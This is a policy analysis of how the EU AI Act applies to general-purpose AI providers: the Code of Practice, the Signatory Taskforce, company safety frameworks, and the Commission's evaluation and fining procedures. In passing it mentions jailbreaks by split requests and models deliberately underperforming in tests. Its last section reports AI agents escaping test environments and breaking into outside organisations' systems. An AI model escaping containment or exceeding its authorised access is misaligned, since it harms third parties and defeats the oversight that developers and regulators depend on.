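Refusing is cheaper only if p is below one twelfth, or about 8 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why the choice depends so much on enforcement. A company has good reason to sign if it expects the AI Office to examine its evidence closely, but less if it expects weak enforcement. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work.

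Refusing to sign can also benefit companies in ways that are hard to measure. A non-signatory can defend its own interpretation of the Act without having publicly promised to follow a stricter one. This could be especially valuable in copyright disputes, where a rightsholder might use a broken commitment as evidence that the company acted carelessly. A non-signatory can also change its methods without checking them against the Code, although it would have to explain the changes to the AI Office.

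Avoiding future obligations is a weaker reason to refuse to sign. The AI Office will send signatories any revised version of the Code and invite them to sign it, so signing now does not commit them to later changes. They can also withdraw. A company that withdrew would lose the promised advantages and would need to have another way ready to meet every duty, but its legal position would be much the same as if it had never signed.

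Signatories can also discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code, in a forum called the Signatory Taskforce. Meta is not a member, even though the interpretations that emerge there could affect how the Office judges Meta's gap analysis.

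## How developers and the AI Office work together after signing

The Code leaves many details open. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final text gives less detail on safety frameworks than the drafts did, and suggested that the Commission may hope companies will reach a consensus. Since January 2026, signatories have discussed such details with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. Developers have also published documents about their compliance, and the Commission has started to publish interpretations of the Code.

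### The Signatory Taskforce

The Taskforce held its founding meeting on 30 January 2026. The AI Office chairs it, and signatories can choose whether to join. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most had joined by early February. The Code had 29 signatories at that time, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

The Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members are in a public document called the Vademecum. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year, and members can ask for more. Members exchange views on the Code's commitments, discuss new research and may comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing. The Taskforce can also gather views from outsiders.

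The Taskforce's comments on guidance do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. If the Office planned guidance on outside evaluators, for example, it could ask the Taskforce for its opinion but could not treat that as the public consultation. The rule does not appear to stop Taskforce members from commenting on a draft before the public sees it, when it is easier to change.

The AI Office modelled the Taskforce on a similar body for the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. Fact-checkers and civil society groups can sign the disinformation code, so they sit in that body alongside online platforms. Only current or potential providers can sign the GPAI Code, which leaves such groups out of the Taskforce.

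### What the meetings covered

The Taskforce met four times in its first six months:

| Meeting in 2026 | Topics | Questions the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Founding of the Taskforce | How signatories should settle differences of interpretation |
| 13 March | Infringing output and contact points for complaints | Which technical safeguards are proportionate, and how quickly to answer a complaint |
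| 27 March | Pooled risk forecasts and scenarios for harmful manipulation | How to predict dangerous capabilities, and what a manipulation test should measure |
| 17 July | Monitoring after release, marginal-risk clauses and information about crawlers | How to use data from real users, when a competitor's conduct matters, and what to tell website owners |

The July meeting is the latest one known, so all four took place before the Commission could impose fines.

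The AI Office publishes only high-level summaries, which leave out commercially confidential matters. In July, it mostly restated the Code's requirements on crawlers, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

The discussion of monitoring covered how data on real use can supplement tests done before release. For example, a model might refuse almost every direct request for help with a weapon during testing, but usage records could later show that people get the same help by splitting the request into harmless-looking questions. Developers can monitor use this way when a model runs on their own servers, but they see much less when people download a model and run it themselves.

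### Pooled forecasts

Under the Code, each signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the signatory must explain its assumptions. The Code also lets signatories consider forecasts they produce jointly with other providers. The March discussion was about such joint forecasts.

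Developers could pool forecasts by each sending its estimate to the AI Office or another intermediary, which would return only the combined result. If five developers estimated their chances of reaching a certain biological-weapons tier within a year at 10, 15, 20, 20 and 35 percent, the intermediary would report the average, 20 percent. The developer that estimated 10 percent would then have reason to check whether it had overlooked something.

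The public is more concerned with whether any of the five will reach the tier. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65) ≈ 68%

If all five depend on the same scientific advances, the figure could be as low as 35 percent, the highest of the individual estimates. Either figure would give the AI Office a stronger reason to prepare than the average. The office could look for qualified evaluators in advance, or ask developers to have safeguards ready sooner.

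Each company defines its own tiers, so the developers would first have to agree on a common event to forecast, such as a given score on the same test. Otherwise, the average would combine dates for different events and mean little.

Forecasts can also reveal when a company expects to have a stronger product. EU competition law restricts exchanges of sensitive plans between rivals, even when the AI Office is present. An intermediary reduces this problem but does not remove it in such a small group, because the developer that gave 35 percent could work out from the overall average that the other four averaged about 16 percent.

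Companies may also have an incentive to predict late dates, because an early date invites questions about whether their safeguards will be ready. The AI Office could discourage this by keeping old forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

### Scenarios for harmful manipulation

Manipulation is difficult to test because a small effect can matter when a campaign reaches millions of people. If AI-written messages changed the votes of one in 200 readers, that could decide a close election. To reliably detect a shift from 50 to 50.5 percent, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups. They also could not ethically run a realistic test on voters during an election.

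Shared scenarios could make developers' reports easier to compare. A scenario might specify the campaign's size, number of fake accounts, budget and audience. Developers could then test the parts they can measure safely, such as how cheaply a model produces convincing messages for different groups.

### Marginal-risk clauses

A safety framework normally commits a developer to hold back a model until its safeguards are good enough. A marginal-risk clause lets the developer accept more risk if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that another model adds little to the existing danger.

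OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains such a clause. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk landscape has changed and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

At the July meeting, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Companies still need to know which circumstances count as exceptional.

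The argument for these clauses is that holding back a careful developer's model may do little for safety if attackers can already use a less safe one, and may even push customers towards the less careful company. But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a competitor's model adds one percentage point to the yearly probability of a major attack. Another developer might calculate that relaxing its own safeguards would add only 0.2 points, because most attackers would use the competitor's model anyway. If five developers reason this way, together they could add as much risk as the competitor did. If the competitor then withdrew its model, attackers could switch to one of the other five.

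The Code may not allow this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring safeguards to ensure that the risks "stemming from the model are acceptable". On a strict reading, a competitor's conduct is irrelevant because it does not change what a developer's own model can do. However, the Code exempts a model from its security commitment on similar grounds, if a more capable one is free to download.

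Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a competitor's model that runs on company servers if the provider offers it in the EU. A developer that wants to invoke the clause should therefore have to show why action against the competitor would not solve the problem. The AI Office may be able to check this, since it receives confidential reports from many of the companies involved.

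### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) explains how the company's work relates to the Code. It cites tests before release, reports on major models, outside testers, and cooperation with the American and British government institutes that test AI. As an example of restricted access, it describes a programme that offers advanced cybersecurity abilities to legitimate defenders.

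The post describes policies more than results, so readers cannot use it to check whether a particular model met a particular measure. OpenAI also does not mention copyright or training summaries in it, although it signed all three chapters and its training summary for GPT-5.2 is dated the day before the post.

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It also uses the document to comply with California's law on frontier AI. The older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy, which may go beyond legal requirements and define catastrophic risk differently.

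The newer document has three tiers for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is useful because a competitor's newer model cannot make OpenAI's look safer. A marginal-risk clause has the opposite effect because it includes the competitor's model in the baseline.

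OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It also commits to "appropriate safety margins", but the public document does not give their size.

The largest gap concerns harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risk categories of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the Code brought back a risk that the company had stopped tracking there. The 2026 document includes manipulation but has no tiers for it and calls the approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing before it.

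The difficulty of the tests is a good practical reason for that view, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. Microsoft made a similar argument during the drafting, and manipulation stayed on the list. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in the full version, but it admits that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach, which suggests that the full version is incomplete too.

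### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, while preparing for the same California law. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic says the document also serves "other regulatory requirements", but it doesn't name the EU Code.

| Risk | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) |
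|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | No threshold | Yes |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Yes |
| Misaligned models and loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Not a category of its own |

The compliance framework covers risks for which Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold, although Anthropic also studies cybersecurity outside that policy. The voluntary policy also covers automated AI research, which is not one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Anthropic goes beyond the summaries the Code requires by publishing Risk Reports every three to six months and letting outside parties review them.

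Keeping two documents lets companies make ambitious promises in a voluntary policy without giving regulators a stricter standard to enforce. But readers have to work out which promises a company treats as part of its legal compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the policies Google and xAI had in force in late 2025. Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, after the Code came out. The new version added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which brought the framework closer to the Code's list of risks.

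xAI dated its Risk Management Framework 20 August 2025, three weeks after it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. The framework sets an unusually concrete limit, since a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in testing. This is easy to check but gives limited protection against persistent attackers. If each reworded request had an independent 4 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

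The comparison lists policies for five companies, including Meta, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies it lists are older than the final Code, so any overlap with the Code reflects existing practice or its drafts. The newer frameworks mainly add risk categories and legal procedures, such as reporting incidents to authorities.

The AI Office receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports, while the public gets only summaries. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how testers bypassed a safeguard could help attackers. But readers cannot tell whether a vague sentence in a summary reflects a detailed plan or no plan.

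### The report on Commitment 8

The study the European Commission published on 28 October 2026 examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk, and what they should prioritise. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. This measure concerns how a company divides the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk.

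The study covers the commitment's other two measures more briefly. Measure 8.2 requires that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 is about a healthy risk culture, in which staff take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

The study combines three kinds of work:

- It interprets the text, taking account of proportionality and the principle of *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a rule effective.
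- It compares the measures with good practice in other industries where safety is critical.
- It turns the results into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

These principles could conflict if, for example, the head of research at a developer with 60 employees also monitored the risks of that research. Proportionality might favour letting a small company combine the two jobs. *Effet utile* favours separating them, because people who monitor their own work may miss its faults or play them down. A reasonable compromise might be for a board member without research duties to do the monitoring, which would cost less than creating a new department.

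The checklist is not binding and carries less weight than guidelines the Commission adopts. A company can still use it to find gaps before the AI Office does. A company that departs from the checklist would be sensible to record why its own arrangement works just as well.

### How the Code is revised

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years. Counted from the Code's publication, the first review is due by 10 July 2027. The European Commission says the Office may start a formal update in response to new technology, changes in risk or experience with applying the Act, and may propose a simpler procedure for such updates.

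Signatories can decline to sign a revised text or withdraw altogether. The Commission has not said in its published answers whether a company that stays with the old version would keep the advantages of signing. If it would lose them, companies would face considerable pressure to accept the changes, even though they could formally refuse.

Guidance is easier to change than the Code itself, because the AI Office can clarify the Code's concepts without asking companies to sign again. It could decide, for example, that an "adequate number" of outside evaluators normally means at least three. The Code's text would stay the same, but a company that had planned to use one evaluator would have to add more or defend its choice. This lets the Office respond quickly, but companies may object if a supposed clarification adds a commitment they never accepted.

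### Whether the Taskforce should be more open

Private meetings can make it easier for companies to admit problems. A developer may be willing to explain that one of its tests no longer works, but not if customers or attackers will find out. Other developers can then avoid the same mistake, and the AI Office learns about practical difficulties before it issues guidance. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, described the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative".

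Companies may find it harder to be candid now that the Office can impose fines. A company that describes a weakness to the Taskforce also reveals it to its regulator and competitors, so it may prefer to discuss general methods and leave out its own failures.

Outsiders have little chance to challenge what companies say. If every developer claims that a safeguard costs too much, there may be no independent engineer present to disagree. Campaigners made the same complaint about the provider workshops during the drafting of the Code. Short summaries give too little detail for anyone to test the claims.

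The AI Office does hear from independent experts elsewhere. The Scientific Panel has contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Advisory Forum has one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests. The Office has presented topics on which it wants the Forum's advice, and members discussed AI companions and agents in November, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

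The Office is also holding an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access like that of its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to submit proposals on questions such as how long evaluators should stay and when a company may redact their findings. Evaluators can apply without having signed the Code, but the Office will choose participants based on their proposals. Those chosen can comment on a combined document before the workshop.

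The case for secrecy is strongest for weaknesses in safeguards and plans for future models, and much weaker for crawler information and complaint procedures, because rightsholders have to use them. The AI Office could invite rightsholders to discussions of those two topics and keep discussions of sensitive safety matters private. It could also publish any interpretation it gives members, with its reasons, soon after each meeting. Meta could then take the interpretation into account in its own compliance work, and critics could object before companies build their procedures around it.

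## How the Commission requests information, tests models and imposes fines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from GPAI providers, test their models, require changes and impose fines. These powers come from Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure, including deadlines and the rights of a company under investigation.

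### How a case could unfold

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. In January 2028, four months after the release, a firm that builds laboratory software on the model finds a serious flaw. The model gives usable help with a biological weapon if someone splits the request into harmless-looking parts. The firm complains to the AI Office, and the case could then go through these steps:

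| Step | Legal basis | Can the Commission skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (formal talks with the provider) | Articles 91 to 93 | Yes |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Yes, except before an evaluation that only checks compliance |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | Yes, except before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk |
| Request for measures, or binding commitments | Article 93 | Yes |
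| Opening of proceedings | Article 5 of the implementing regulation | Apparently not, if it wants to impose a fine |
| Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | Article 101 | No |
| Access to the file | Article 8 of the implementing regulation | Only if the provider does not ask for it |
| Decision on a fine | Article 101 | Yes, by closing the case |
| Court review | Article 101 | The provider decides whether to sue |

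Article 89 gives companies that build on someone else's model the right to complain about its provider. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the channel for these complaints and separate channels for the general public and whistleblowers. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a company's complaint, it must hear the company before closing them, a right other complainants do not have. In return, the company must accept that the developer's outside lawyers may see the documents it hands over.

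The AI Office starts by asking the developer for its test results and an explanation of how it obtained them. In the request, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer replies that its testers did not disable the model's trained refusals and asked the model each question five times.

The Office suspects that these tests were too weak and, after consulting the AI Board, decides to evaluate the model itself. If the case had begun with a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, the Office could have gone straight to this step, because an evaluation that investigates a systemic risk does not require an earlier request for information.

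If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it, such as better filters. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that does not comply can be fined.

The developer may prefer to offer commitments, such as blocking the split requests and repeating its tests with the refusals switched off. The Commission can make these commitments binding and end the matter, which would probably reduce the danger sooner than a long dispute over a fine. But the Commission would not have to decide whether the original tests breached Article 55, so other developers would learn less about how much testing the law requires.

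### Interim measures

The Commission may not be able to wait for an evaluation if anyone can reproduce the dangerous answers. Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

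The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention them, and an implementing act may only set out how to carry out a law. The EU's laws on digital platforms, by contrast, expressly give the Commission this power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it have a model withdrawn, so the implementing act only allows it to act sooner.

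It is also unclear how the Commission would punish a provider that ignored an interim order. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with measures under Article 93, but does not list interim measures. The Commission would probably have to base the fine on the underlying infringement.

### Access to the model

The Commission requests access by a decision that sets a time limit and specifies the technical means. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't frustrate the tests with a slow connection. The regulation lists several kinds of access, which could answer different questions in the biological-weapons case:

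| Access to | What evaluators could find out |
|---|---|
| The interface that customers use (API) | Whether the model on sale still answers split requests |
| Internal versions and tools | What the model can do with fewer safeguards |
| The model's weights | Whether further training brings out abilities that ordinary tests miss |
| Source code | Whether the filters work as the developer described |
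| Hosting infrastructure | How well the developer protects the weights from theft |
| The system's state during a conversation | How changes inside the system affect an answer |

The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A demand for the weights would be hard to justify if the complaint were about missing copyright documents, but API access alone might be too little to evaluate a model suspected of deliberately performing badly in tests.

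The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train its next model version to handle them. But logs also help companies detect intruders, and without them it could be harder to find out who copied the weights if a leak happened during the evaluation. The regulation therefore lets the Commission demand this only as far as is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

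Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to a model only if the company agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that once the Commission's powers began, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

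### How the Commission chooses independent experts

The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It normally finds them through a call for expressions of interest, and it can keep a list of successful applicants for later cases. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

The Commission judges an expert's independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier work for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is useful because the field is small and many experienced evaluators have worked for developers. Experts must declare their interests, protect business secrets and follow security protocols.

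The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can end the appointment in response only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. A developer could meet this standard by showing that the expert owned shares in a competitor, but probably not by showing past criticism of the company.

### From preliminary findings to the courts

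Suppose the evaluators confirm the problem and the developer refuses to change its tests. The Commission opens proceedings and, on Friday 1 September 2028, sends its preliminary findings. The developer must have at least 21 days to reply. Because the period starts on the next working day and cannot end on a weekend, the earliest possible deadline is Monday 25 September. The developer can ask for more time, but only before the deadline.

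The reply may not exceed 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters on each. Annexes that only provide evidence don't count towards the limit. The developer could therefore attach thousands of test results, but would have to make its argument in the main document.

The company can also ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, without other parties' business secrets. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not show it to the company. This protects competitors whose information is in the file, such as test results that the Commission used for comparison. But the company's own engineers, who may be best able to spot a flaw in that comparison, might never see the underlying data.

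The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel. The outside experts might therefore see a test result but not the panel's discussion of it, though the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

After the reply, the Commission can fine the developer or close the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the developer breaks a binding commitment, the original information was misleading, or the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

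The developer can challenge a fine in the EU courts, but the courts can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it. Judges would have to decide whether tests with refusals switched on met Article 55's "state of the art" standard. The developer could point out that the Code requires tests with fewer safeguards only "where appropriate", and the Commission would have to explain why such tests were appropriate in this case.

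The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but a request for information or another investigative step restarts the period. If a provider stopped a breach on 1 March 2028 and received a request on 1 March 2030, the deadline would move from March 2033 to March 2035. Further restarts could extend it to March 2038 at the latest, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

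### How large a fine can be

The ceiling depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × turnover and €15 million

With a turnover of €20 billion, the developer can be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent would be only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million instead, which is 15 percent of its turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

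For most other fines under the Act, the lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies. Article 101 has no such rule, but the Commission must still keep every fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently.

The same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. A developer therefore can't count on getting a smaller fine by withholding damaging test results.

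For a large provider, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. If the developer made a fifth of its €20 billion in annual sales in the EU, it would lose roughly €600 million in sales during eight weeks off the market. Restricting the model might therefore be the stronger threat, but it would also hurt the laboratory firm and every other customer that depends on the model.

### How the final rules differ from the draft

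The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026. PPC Land (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft in detail.

| Topic | March draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time for a reply | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logging | The provider may have to "disable and remove" it | The provider may have to disable it |
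| Access | Up to the level that the provider's employees have | Can go beyond employee level, but must be appropriate to the evaluation |
| Experts' contracts | With the provider, over the previous 12 months | With any provider, over at least the previous 12 months |
| Length of a reply | 50 pages | 50 pages |

The change on logging is small but practical, because a company can switch a disabled logging tool back on after the evaluation, while removing the tool could mean rebuilding part of its systems.

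In comments sent on the day the draft appeared, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the reference to employees' access. It argued that the standard would vary between providers, and asked for "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The final wording, "appropriate to the objectives", is close to this request but less strict. But the Commission kept the reference to employees and added that access is "not limited to" their level.

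The association also complained that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply, and the final regulation does not add one. A provider can ask the EU courts to annul a decision requesting access, but it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

*European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, contrasted the broad access powers with the tight rules on a company's defence. The extra week reduces this imbalance, but 21 days is still short for repeating a complicated test. A developer that wants to answer an evaluation with its own experiments would need to start them before the preliminary findings arrive.

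### The October 2026 draft on AI systems

A second draft, dated 12 October 2026, also deals with limitation periods and access to the file, but it does not apply to fines on model providers under Article 101. It covers AI systems that the Commission supervises directly under the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These are systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

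If the Commission investigated Google's Gemini model, it would follow the July regulation. For the Gemini app, it would follow the October rules once it has adopted them. The time limits would be similar, with five years to impose a fine and a maximum of ten if the period restarts. But the Omnibus lets the Commission carry out inspections and impose daily penalty payments for systems like the app, while for models, Article 101, as adopted in 2024, provides only for fines.

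The consultation on the second draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission plans to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, did not name the recipients but told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request about security because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

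The security requests covered four topics:

- how developers protect models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Article 55 mentions cybersecurity but does not explicitly mention outside evaluators or monitoring after release, both of which the Code covers in detail. The topics therefore suggest that the Office reads the broad duties in Article 55 with the Code in mind.

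According to Mätzler, the Office expected recipients to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose and carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation and, if necessary, appointed a representative in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer additional questions about Article 55. A company that had waited for the Office to classify its model would have found it hard to answer on time.

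The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request; it must first make the request binding by a formal decision. According to Euractiv, the Commission would follow a similar sequence under the AI Act and send a second request before fining a company for not answering. However, Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, including the first.

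Virkkunen mentioned the requests again in a speech at the International AI Summit in Dublin, according to a news report of 14 October summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. She did not announce an evaluation or a fine.

### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

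Companies write their own Frameworks and Model Reports, so the Office needs people who can judge whether a test is sound. According to Agence Europe, most of the about 40 staff in its AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview companies' staff during investigations. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

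Even so, the Office could not examine every model closely. If half the safety unit worked on evaluations, and each evaluation took six people three months, the unit could finish about 13 a year. Tens of models may soon exceed the 10^25 threshold. Outside experts could help the Office complete more evaluations, but its staff would still have to supervise them and defend the results against a well-funded company.

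Members of Parliament and campaigners want the Commission to do more. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter calling on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary. Uuk reports that they also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computation and test results.

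The second request is easier to support than the first. The Commission can evaluate a model without first concluding that the company broke the law, and the evaluation can show whether the developer's own tests are reliable. Moving quickly to fines would be riskier. If the Commission lost its first case because its own tests were poor, other companies would have more reason to resist its requests.

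The Omnibus should help because, according to a European Parliament summary, it requires the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources.

The Scientific Panel adds expertise but not full-time staff. The European Commission appoints its members for renewable 24-month terms, and most of them work in academia. Virkkunen met the panel in early October, and the panel held its special meeting on losses of control on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that leading laboratories had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported. If they are right, the Office can't rely on written answers alone, because a company may leave out incidents it failed to notice or chose not to disclose.

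The EU could close this gap by placing safety teams inside the laboratories. Article 2 of the implementing regulation comes close by allowing evaluators the same access as employees, but only for a particular evaluation and its objectives. A permanent team could follow training as it happened and ask engineers about problems that never reached a written report. It would also learn a great deal about unreleased products, and its members might become reluctant to criticise people they worked beside every day. The Commission would probably need the developer's consent or a change in the law to keep the team there between evaluations.

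## Whether the duties cover testing and internal use

The first dispute over the Commission's new powers concerns models in testing. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts testing before a model's release.

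### From voluntary documents to possible proceedings

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

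News reports give different dates for the requests. Both companies had already received requests in the Office's first round on 24 August. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October. In late November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more detail.

Some of the confusion probably comes from speeches by Commissioner Virkkunen. On 14 October she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as topics of the requests, and the August letters covered the same topics. Five days earlier, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she had told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. She was probably describing the August letters, although the press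 connected her remarks with the incidents.

The questions reported in November were more specific. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc describes the October requests in similar terms, so both accounts may concern the same letters. Most likely, the Commission sent general questions in August and detailed questions about the incidents in October.

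Both companies had replied by 4 December, when Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against them. These could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

On 18 September, Google disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The proceedings Bloomberg described concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

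### The argument that the Act does not apply

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. The argument has four premises:

1. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a provider puts the model on the market.
2. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3 leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 55 covers only GPAI models with systemic risk, so it does not cover these.
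3. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, and an escape is not a supply.
4. The agents ran on models that the companies had not yet placed on the market.

If all four premises hold, Article 55 did not apply when the agents escaped, however much damage they did.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when it reached real companies' systems. But the Act defines such testing as a way to gather data on how an AI system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well.

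The definition in Article 3 is harder for the Commission to overcome than the exemption in Article 2(8), because it excludes the model itself from the category that Chapter V regulates. Article 2(8) exempts an activity, so one could argue that the exemption does not cover consequences outside the laboratory.

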